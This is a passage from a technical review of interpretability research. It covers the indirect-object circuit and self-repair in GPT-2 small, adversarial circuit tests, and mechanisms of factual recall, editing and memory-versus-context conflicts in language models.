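The strongest of those interventions reverses both signals in the S-inhibition heads. These few heads hold an intermediate result, mainly the location of the repeated name, and the reversal changes the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. The name movers then copy "John" almost as strongly as they had copied "Mary". A set of unrelated rules would be unlikely to produce such an orderly reversal.

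The two signals combine in a way that is less typical of an algorithm. A program that looked up a location would ignore the name stored there, but in GPT-2 small the name shifts the score by about one logit in either direction. Even so, the two signals differ from the arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B, where different neurons handle different ranges and digits. Both signals come from the second occurrence of "John" and are available in every sentence of the task, so they are better understood as two versions of one intermediate result than as two rules for different cases.

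The evidence therefore favors a short algorithm whose steps are soft and spread over several heads. It is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues state, because it avoids a repeated token and relies on unexplained components to find the names. It also describes only average behavior, since most of their measurements pool sentences from all 15 templates. The model could rely more on the duplicate-token heads in some sentences and more on the induction heads in others, and the pooled results would look the same.

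## Removing heads and changing prompts in the indirect-object circuit

Researchers have since tested this account more rigorously by removing the heads that seem most essential and by changing the prompts so that the stated algorithm should fail.

### GPT-2 small without its name movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary", measured by the logit difference, fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy "Mary" to the output.

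They repeated path patching on the damaged model to see which heads now contributed most to the output. The main contributors were now heads that had contributed only a little before. The negative name movers, which normally lower the logit for "Mary", lowered it less, and one of them (10.7) now raised the logit difference. Some S-inhibition heads also contributed directly to the output.

From the heads that had taken over, Wang and colleagues picked eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and called them backup name movers. They describe this cutoff as arbitrary. In the intact model, the eight heads behave in quite different ways:

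| Backup heads | Behavior while the name movers are intact |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Closely resemble the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John", and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John", and seems to copy the subject of the clause |

At least one of these heads changes its behavior when the name movers are removed. In the minimality test, Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from the isolated circuit, which left a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six backup heads one after another then lowered it to 0.81. The largest single drop, 0.42, came from removing head 11.2. That head normally favors "John", so removing it should have raised the logit difference. It must have been supporting "Mary" by then, and it cannot have done so through a later head because it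 is in the model's last layer.

### Dropout and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behavior in a model of about seven billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, following the design of its Chinchilla models. They ablated one whole layer at a time and tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

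They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and lets the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

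In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Self-repair is the broader term for any tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one.

They also found compensation of another kind. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer is missing. McGrath and colleagues call the lowering erasure. A simple model shows why an ablation experiment alone cannot distinguish erasure from a true replacement. Suppose a component outputs *x*, which normally equals some input *u*, and the final output is

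*y* = *x* + *f*

where *f* is the response of later components. If *f* always equals −*x*, later components erase the contribution and *y* is 0 whether or not the researcher ablates *x*. If *f* is 0 normally but becomes *u* when *x* is missing, later components replace the contribution and *y* is always *u*. In both cases, ablating *x* appears to do nothing. In the erasure case, however, the component never affected the output to begin with.

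These responses were strongest around the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did more of the compensating after ablations in earlier layers, and MLPs did more after later ones. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues showed that a model can repair itself without dropout. They conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout might still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small. Their experiment also ablated whole layers on a different task, so it doesn't show that the backup name movers would form without dropout. As an alternative, they conjecture that training steps may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor networks that can cope with the damage.

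### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on general text. For the Pythia family of models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the text collection on which those models were trained. They resample-ablated one head at a time and computed

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

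Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

When heads in the later layers of several model families were ablated, the rest of the model compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. For some heads with sizable direct effects, the size of the effect on a given token had no clear relation to how much ablating the head hurt the prediction.

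Part of the repair involves no attention head or MLP at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer applies layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Heads that promote the correct token often push in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Ablating one then shortens the vector, the model divides by a smaller number *S*′, and everything that remains grows. For a head whose output goes straight to the final residual stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

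change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, but the 2% rescaling adds 0.30, offsetting more than half of that loss, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured. For one head of Pythia-160M, *S*/*S*′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. With zero ablation, the ratio was above 1 on all of those tokens, which is another reason to be wary of that method. Much of the remaining repair comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase part of a head's contribution, and these neurons differ between prompts.

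Normalization can't explain much of the compensation in the name task if the rescaling there is similarly small. It multiplies the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same factor, so a 2% increase in that factor adds only about 2% to the remaining logit difference.

Copy suppression by the negative name movers explains more of the backup behavior. If a researcher removes the name movers, the negative ones have less to suppress, so some of the lost logit difference returns without any other head taking over. Rushing and Nanda describe this as a partial explanation, and the effect resembles the weakened erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in MLPs.

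### Spare copies or separate rules?

The backup heads could be spares that perform the same step as the name movers. They could also follow separate rules that happen to favor the same name, in which case the stated algorithm would be only one of several contributors to the answer.

The best evidence that the backup heads are spare copies of the name movers comes from removing a different class of heads, the four S-inhibition heads. Without them, the circuit lost nearly all of its logit difference, even though the name movers and all eight backup heads were still there. If the backup heads had their own way of finding the right name, the circuit should have kept more of its preference for "Mary". The backup heads seem to depend on the same intermediate result as the name movers, the location of the repeated name.

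"Spare copy" oversimplifies what some of the backup heads do. Four of the eight do not single out "Mary" in the intact model, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear why or how the heads compensate. A more direct test would be to ablate the name movers and then reverse the position and token signals. If the backup heads are copies, they should switch to "John" just as the name movers do.

The variation that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses different rules for different sentences of the name task. Components that respond to different inputs are typical of a heuristic ensemble, but Rushing and Nanda studied how models compensate for damage on all kinds of text. Changing the prompts tests more directly whether GPT-2 small uses different rules within the name task.

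### Repeating the correct name

The stated algorithm drops any name that occurs twice, so it has no name left to output when both do. Wang and colleagues created this situation by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, in which John gives something away.

The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The extra length did not cause this, because when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, so that his name occurred three times, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model ranked the wrong name higher on only 0.4% of prompts.

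The circuit analysis therefore predicted a real weakness. Wang and colleagues add that, with enough effort, someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The prediction was only partly right. A model with no way left to choose between the names would be wrong about half the time, but GPT-2 small still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of cases.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the circuit itself on such prompts. They wrote 200 prompts of each kind, inserting "Mary was happy" for the doubled version and adding "Mary sat on a bench" for the tripled one. They then compared the full model's logit difference with the original circuit's:

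| Mentions of "Mary" before the blank | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model performs worse as "Mary" is repeated, as one would expect if the extra mentions interfere with its detection of repeated names. The circuit contains only some of the model's parts, but its performance barely drops, and on the tripled prompts its logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's.

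### Why the circuit beats the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to the ablation that researchers use to test it:

1. Wang and colleagues found the circuit with sentences that repeat only "John". The paths that mattered for detecting repetition started at the second "John", so the circuit includes those paths and leaves out the corresponding paths from other words.
2. To test the circuit, a researcher mean-ablates everything outside it. On a doubled prompt, this also cuts the paths that start at the second "Mary".
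3. In the full model, duplicate-token head 3.0 responds about equally to the two repeated names. In the circuit, it responds mainly to "John".
4. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same imbalance, and so does S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, 8.6 divides its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it puts more than twice as much on "John".
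5. The name movers therefore receive a strong signal to avoid "John" and little or no signal to avoid "Mary", so they copy "Mary".

They call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject, John. Keeping the paths from "John" and cutting those from "Mary" in effect marks the wrong name in advance, whereas the model has to determine which repeated name to avoid. The high scores in the table are therefore no evidence that the circuit works well on new prompts.

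The effect also casts some doubt on faithfulness scores from the original prompts. On those prompts, the test preserves exactly the paths that the researchers already know to be relevant. The ablation can remove competing signals from elsewhere in the prompt, and the score can still be close to 1 if those signals are weak on the tested sentences.

### How the full model handles two repeated names

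To find out how the full model handles the changed prompts, Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and restored some of the paths the test had cut. For doubled prompts, adding ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model, with a logit difference of 1.621 compared with the model's 2.118. For tripled prompts, they added ten more from the third "Mary" and got a logit difference of 0.974, compared with the model's 1.227.

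The resulting circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. The original's 110 connections make up 92% of the doubled-name circuit and 85% of the tripled-name circuit. Nainani and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the circuit generalizes by reusing its parts.

The overlap is weak evidence because the search started with the original circuit and only added to it, which guarantees full overlap. Better evidence comes from repeating path patching on the new prompts. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other head affected the output enough to count as a new name mover. However, the new circuits recover only about three quarters of the model's logit difference, so other heads may also contribute.

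These results do fit a narrower version of the stated algorithm. The model detects repeated tokens the same way for every repeated name, so "Mary" triggers the detection just as "John" does, and the resulting signals conflict in the S-inhibition heads. The errors therefore come mostly from one identifiable step, as they would in an algorithm whose input violates one of its assumptions.

The step that resolves the conflict looks more like a set of heuristics. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even when "Mary" also repeats, which helps explain why the model usually succeeds. Nainani and colleagues did not establish why these heads attend more to "John". In these prompts, "John" is always the last name before the blank, so a simple bias toward recent names would be enough to explain the pattern.

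Both the model and the doubled-name circuit also do better when "Mary" is the first name in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this effect probably arises in previous-token head 2.2, which puts far more attention on whichever name comes first. Their evidence is mainly the head's attention pattern, and they leave a detailed study of the mechanism to later work. But a rule that depends on which name came first has nothing to do with who is giving and who is receiving.

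### Looking for the circuit's worst cases

Average scores can hide rare failures, even on prompts of the original kind. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore searched for inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree most. They paired each of 1,000 sentences from the name task with each of 1,000 corrupted sentences containing unrelated names, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they resample-ablated everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted sentence.

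They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a token and *q* the probability that the circuit gives it, the divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of less than 1%.

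The mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. The worst pair combined "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with a sentence in which Daniel gives a drink in a garden. The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

Romantic objects were common among the failures. Of the ten worst pairs, four involved a kiss and two a necklace, though the other four involved a basketball. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, the results for "kiss" and "necklace" were again especially bad. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. Another possibility is that the circuit is missing components that carry information about gender, since in each of the ten worst pairs a man gives something to a woman and the corrupted sentence contains only men's names.

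These numbers depend heavily on the choice of corrupted sentences. Earlier tests used corrupted sentences with the same place and object as the original, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any combination. When they matched the place and object, the mean divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59 and the maximum from 14.64 to 8.83. Most of the mean divergence therefore came from inserting an unrelated place and object into the rest of the model.

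They defend the harsher test by pointing out that Wang and colleagues' explanation does not refer to places or objects, so changing them should not matter. This is a fair test of whether the circuit can reproduce the model's full output. But the circuit was meant to explain only how the model chooses between the two names, and the test is less fair for that purpose because an answer of "them" reveals little about the choice.

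The matched pairs provide stronger evidence because the circuit sometimes picks the wrong name in them with high confidence. In one case, Jacob gives a necklace after he and Stephen have had fun at a house. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" by a wide margin. Such failures are rare, since 99% of the matched pairs have a divergence below 2.5. But the sentences where the circuit fails look ordinary, and nobody could have predicted these failures from the stated algorithm.

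The same researchers found no such failure in a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years, where a period that began in 1694, for example, must end in a later year. Even on its ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

### Circuits for individual prompts

The circuits discussed so far each describe a whole set of prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++. When a head attends from one token to another, the method splits the residual stream at both positions into the contributions of earlier components, and splits each contribution into directions that affect the head's attention. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention to the other token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are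 the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating the procedure on the components that produced those signals traces the circuit backward.

They applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. The circuits for individual prompts fell into distinct clusters, each corresponding to a family of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller differences in wording.

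The same heads also received systematically different signals in different clusters. Franco and colleagues interpret this as evidence of distinct mechanisms for identifying the right name. If so, a complete overlap of heads, as in the circuits for doubled and tripled names, can hide differences in how the heads work together. Franco and colleagues also found that the model reused components across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

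This is the best evidence so far that GPT-2 small does not treat all sentences of the task alike. It agrees with the effect of name order that Nainani and colleagues found on doubled prompts. It does not show an ensemble, however, because a procedure with one branch for each name order would also produce clusters and could still be a short algorithm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn more generally that circuits can differ in structure but compute the same thing.

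To settle this, researchers would have to swap signals between clusters. If a signal from a sentence with one name order had the intended effect in a sentence with the other, the two clusters would be using interchangeable versions of the same intermediate result. The descriptions of the signals are also not always reliable. Franco and colleagues had a language model write them, and by their statistical test, the descriptions fit reliably for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

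### An audit of the model's failures

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, examined the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. They measured an accuracy of 79.7% on 300 prompts, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their percentage as within the range that Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies scored answers differently. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if "Mary" had a higher logit than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate the next few tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and required the first word to be the correct name. A model that continues with "the" or "her" fails this stricter test but can still pass the first one. Such continuations are quite possible, since the correct name had an average probability of only 49% in Wang and colleagues' study.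 The templates and word lists also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole difference between the percentages.

Most of the failures involved a single object. When the prompt was about giving someone "the keys", the model failed 42 times out of 45, or 93.3%. With the other seven objects, it failed 19 times out of 255, or 7.5%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, to look for an explanation. The feature most strongly associated with failure was on average 56 times as active in failed prompts as in successful ones, and its automatic label referred to cryptographic keys. This suggested that GPT-2 small was confusing door keys with encryption keys, and that this disrupted its choice of name.

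The explanation failed their own checks. Removing the feature from the activations did not fix the failures, and accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. When they generated new sets of prompts from five random seeds, the model failed on 75% to 93% of the keys prompts in every set, but this feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one. The feature probably just detects the word "keys".

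The scoring method doesn't show how the model went wrong on these prompts. It may have ranked the giver's name above the recipient's, which would be a failure of the circuit's main step. Or it may have ranked the two names correctly but put a different word above both, which would not count against the account of how it chooses between them. Comparing the logits of the two names on the same 45 prompts would show which happened.

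## Measuring each component's contribution: recall of facts

In the name task, the right answer is in the prompt, but to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model has to get "Italy" from its weights. Researchers call this factual recall and divide each fact into a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (being in a country) and an attribute (Italy).

Wang and colleagues explained only how the model chooses between two names. In factual recall, the model has to find both the right kind of word and the right word of that kind.

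### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), is a form of patching that looks for the activations a fact depends on. It uses three runs of the model, for example on "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model usually loses the answer.
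3. In the restored run, she keeps the noise but puts back one saved activation, at one layer and one token position.

The restored activation matters if it makes "Seattle" more probable than in the corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, recalls 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation to its original value, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

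The researchers then repeated the restorations with the MLPs at the subject's last token fixed to their corrupted values. Restoring activations from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring those from higher layers kept most of its effect. The middle MLPs therefore convert early information about the subject into a form the model needs to produce the answer. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that these MLPs look up properties of the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

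As Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda recount in *Summing Up The Facts* (2023), Geva and colleagues developed this into an account with three stages:

1. **Subject enrichment.** MLPs add many facts about the Colosseum to the residual stream at the last token of its name. The words "is in the country of" come later, so this happens before the model has processed what the prompt asks for.
2. **Relation propagation.** Information about the relation moves to the final position.
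3. **Attribute extraction.** Attention heads at the final position take the requested attribute from the enriched subject.

This would be an algorithm in the sense used here, with the enriched subject as its intermediate result. Chughtai and colleagues disagree about the last stage. They examined what individual heads extract and found that most are much less selective than the account implies.

### Splitting the answer's score

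Their main tool was direct logit attribution, which uses the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of everything the components have added to it. If *u* is the output vector for "Italy", *c* is what one component adds at the final position, and *S* is the scaling factor from layer normalization, then

contribution of the component to the logit of "Italy" = (*u* · *c*) / *S*

and the contributions of all components add up to the logit. Chughtai and colleagues also subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising every token's score equally changes nothing.

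Each attention head's contribution can be split further, because a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to. For example, head 23.22 of Pythia-2.8b adds 1.26 to the logit of "Italy", of which 0.96 comes from the subject, "The Colosseum", and 0.30 from the relation, "is in the country of".

Any transformer's logits can be split into a sum this way, so Chughtai and colleagues require more than a sum before they call recall additive. Several components must independently raise the correct answer's logit, they must differ in which other tokens they raise, and their contributions must together favor the correct answer even where a single component would favor something else.

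They wrote 106 prompts covering 10 relations, such as playing a sport, having a capital city or belonging to a company, and studied mainly Pythia-2.8b. They kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually the highest. They distinguished four kinds of contribution at the final position:

| Contribution | What it promotes | Share of the correct answer's logit |
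|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, including ones the prompt does not ask for | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the right kind, such as countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both of these, with a preference for the correct answer | 27% |
| MLPs | Many answers of the right kind | 30% |

The shares exclude several components that lower the correct answer's logit. A head counts as a subject head if its contribution from the subject's tokens is on average more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens, and as a relation head if the opposite is true. The researchers acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

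Subject heads often extract facts that are irrelevant to the question. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. The outputs of relation heads, by contrast, depend little on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues patched the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different people or places, and performance did not fall on average.

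The model's final ranking shows traces of both. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" comes first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and Rome is closely connected to it but is not a country.

### An example with invented numbers

The invented numbers below show how two misleading signals can produce the right answer. Each row gives the amounts added to three logits.

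| Signal (invented values) | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "The Colosseum" | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| From "is in the country of" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The subject signal alone would produce "Rome", and the relation signal would produce "Spain". Their sum favors "Italy", which would have a probability of about 73% if these were the only three candidates. If the prompt asked for a city instead, the subject signal could stay the same, and a relation signal that promotes cities would make "Rome" the most likely answer.

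In Llama3-8B's arithmetic, different prompts depend on different neurons, but in fact recall the components play the same roles for every subject. One part of the model scores possible answers by their association with the subject, another scores them by how well they fit the relation, and the sum of the scores selects an answer that fits both. Because this short description covers a general method, additive recall is closer to an algorithm than it seems from its many partial signals.

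### Whether one contribution is enough

To test how much each contribution matters, Chughtai and colleagues cut its direct path to the output. They left its effects on other components alone, so that self-repair would not hide the damage. The table shows how much the model's loss rose for four of the relations:

| Relation | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
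|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Plays in the league called the | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

For the country prompts, the original loss corresponds to a typical probability of 60% for the correct answer. Without the subject heads the probability is 17%, and without the relation heads it is under 2%. For the sport prompts, removing the subject heads lowers the typical probability only from 51% to 45%.

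These results show that the model's confidence depends on all four contributions, though to very different degrees. They do not show how often the top answer changes, because the loss can rise while "Italy" stays in first place. The experiment also does not test whether one contribution could produce the answer without the others. Relation heads and the MLPs clearly could not, since they hardly distinguish between subjects. This is less clear for subject heads, because when the researchers applied several country-related subject heads directly to the enriched "Colosseum", the top token was "Italy".

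The choice of facts probably also favors additivity. The researchers preferred relations with a limited set of common answers, such as sports and countries, which a model can easily promote as a group. They report that the same pattern holds for rarer kinds of answer, but individual components' contributions are often harder to see.

Larger models may be less additive. In Pythia-6.9b, head 26.6 promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Information about the player had therefore reached the word "sport" before the head attended to it, so the subject and relation signals were no longer separate.

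### A lookup in ordered stages

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a mechanism that looks more like a lookup procedure. Its main experiments used GPT-2 small and 225 prompts that ask for a country's capital, made by combining 15 templates with 15 countries.

Lv and colleagues applied the model's output weights to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which words scored highest. At the final position, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They compare this to a program that receives "France" as its input and then applies a function, get_capital.

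Lv and colleagues used path patching to identify heads 9.8 and 10.0, which carry the country's name to the final position. Head 10.0 is also one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues found. To see what the MLPs do next, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming residual stream, plus a remaining vector. They found that in some late MLPs this vector pushes the residual stream toward the capital's name.

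The stages overlap, however. Head 9.8 can itself convert some countries into their capitals, even when it receives only the country's initial embedding. If the remaining vector is the same for every country, the model applies its "function" by adding a fixed vector, which is hard to distinguish from an additive cue that favors capitals.

The two readings differ mainly on whether the relation controls what the heads take from the subject. In a strict lookup it does, so a head would not return a sport when the answer should be a country. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that fit this description, all for attributes related to countries. One of them, head 17.2, attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or city.

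But the additive account covers only the end of the process. Direct logit attribution counts what components write at the final position, so it misses the contribution of an MLP that enriches "Colosseum" earlier in the prompt, although causal tracing shows that the answer depends on that MLP. In the best-supported account, the model first enriches the subject, then adds up signals from the subject and the relation at the final position.

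### Many layers and more than one route

The enrichment stage is also less tidy than causal tracing suggested. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studied 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to find which layers have to process the subject.

They first looked for the earliest layer after which the subject needs no more processing. They copied the subject's activation from a given layer into all later ones and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

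They then searched for layers the model could skip on the way there. To skip a layer for a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they gave it activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. Each remaining layer received the output of the previous remaining one. Almost all facts needed several layers. A third of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer in between.

Extending the search into deeper layers revealed an alternative path for about 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended in much later layers. It is unclear whether the models use them in normal operation, as it is for backup heads.

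Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their results are evidence against a single storage site, but don't show how the layers work together. The layers could carry out successive steps, each using the result of the one before, or they could each add a small amount of evidence until the total is large enough. In either case, removing any layer from a minimal set would make the answer fail.

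### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues had supported their claim about storage by changing facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output weights *W* of one MLP as a table that converts keys into values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers computed a key *k* that represents "Space Needle" and a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then changed *W* so that

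*Wk* = *v*

while disturbing the other entries as little as possible.

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, ROME inserted 99.8% of them into GPT-2 XL, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer inserted 99.6%. Successfully inserting a fact is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to a harder set of false statements. On this set, ROME's edits carried over to new phrasings without changing what the model said about other subjects, while each competing method achieved only one of the two.

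Hase and colleagues raised a serious objection to causal tracing in 2023. If causal tracing found where a model stores a fact, it should also predict where an edit works best. But according to Hochman and colleagues, the 2023 study showed that the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places that localization methods identify.

An edit can succeed without changing the original fact, because it only has to change something that later components use. Hochman and colleagues suggest that successful edits intervene at a necessary step in processing the subject, wherever the knowledge is stored. This is plausible, but their experiments patched activations rather than editing weights. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting another possibility, that ROME may simply introduce a "loud" fact. On the additive account, a strong enough signal could outweigh the old fact without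 replacing it.

Despite the objection, the causal tracing results still show that the answer depends on the activations of the middle MLPs at the subject's last token. But the objection undermines the inference that the fact is stored there.

### Memory against the prompt

A prompt can also contradict what a model has memorized. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

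Pythia-1.4b gave the memorized capital 43% of the time and the capital stated in the prompt 26% of the time. It gave the memorized capital more often when the country was common in its training data, and larger models did so more often overall.

Yu and colleagues used logit attribution to find heads that favor either the capital given in the prompt or the one the model memorized. When they multiplied the value vectors of one "memory head", 15.7, by −0.7, the model gave the capital from the prompt 86.2% of the time and the memorized one 4%.

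This shows that one head can change which answer the model gives, but not that it normally determines the answer. A negative multiplier makes the head suppress the memorized answer, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head. Increasing the head's influence raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. The head also appears to promote geographical words rather than true answers in general. When the researchers applied the same change to other kinds of facts, memorized answers and answers from the prompt both became less common, and the model gave more invalid answers.

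Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioral experiments on 31 models. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, but the effect of a country's frequency was clear in only 17 of the 31 and disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models may have seen enough text to learn even rare facts well. Alternatively, the researchers' measure of frequency, which came from general word counts, may not match the training data. (Frequency matters for recall without any conflict too: *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that the quality of recalled scholarly references rises with both model size and how well the training data covers the topic.)

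Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with openings such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8b, inserting about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. Similar insertions lowered that share in some other models.

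Such swings would be expected if two nearly equal totals compete, because a small addition to either could reverse the result. They are harder to reconcile with a fixed rule such as "prefer the prompt". But the behavior alone does not establish that the model sums fixed contributions, and there is evidence that it does not. Fouilhé and colleagues report that, according to work by Li and colleagues (2025), memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the combined effect of several interventions is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects.

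### Known names and the default refusal

If recall adds a signal from the subject to one from the relation, the relation signal should still produce a plausible guess when the subject is unknown. Claude 3.5 Haiku produces such a guess when it continues a text. It completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it has no information about such a person. When it responds as an assistant, its answer is an apology for not being able to find a record of him.

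*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the difference using attribution graphs, which diagram how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In the Batkin question, features related to sports promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes an apology more strongly.

The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when the model is talking with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

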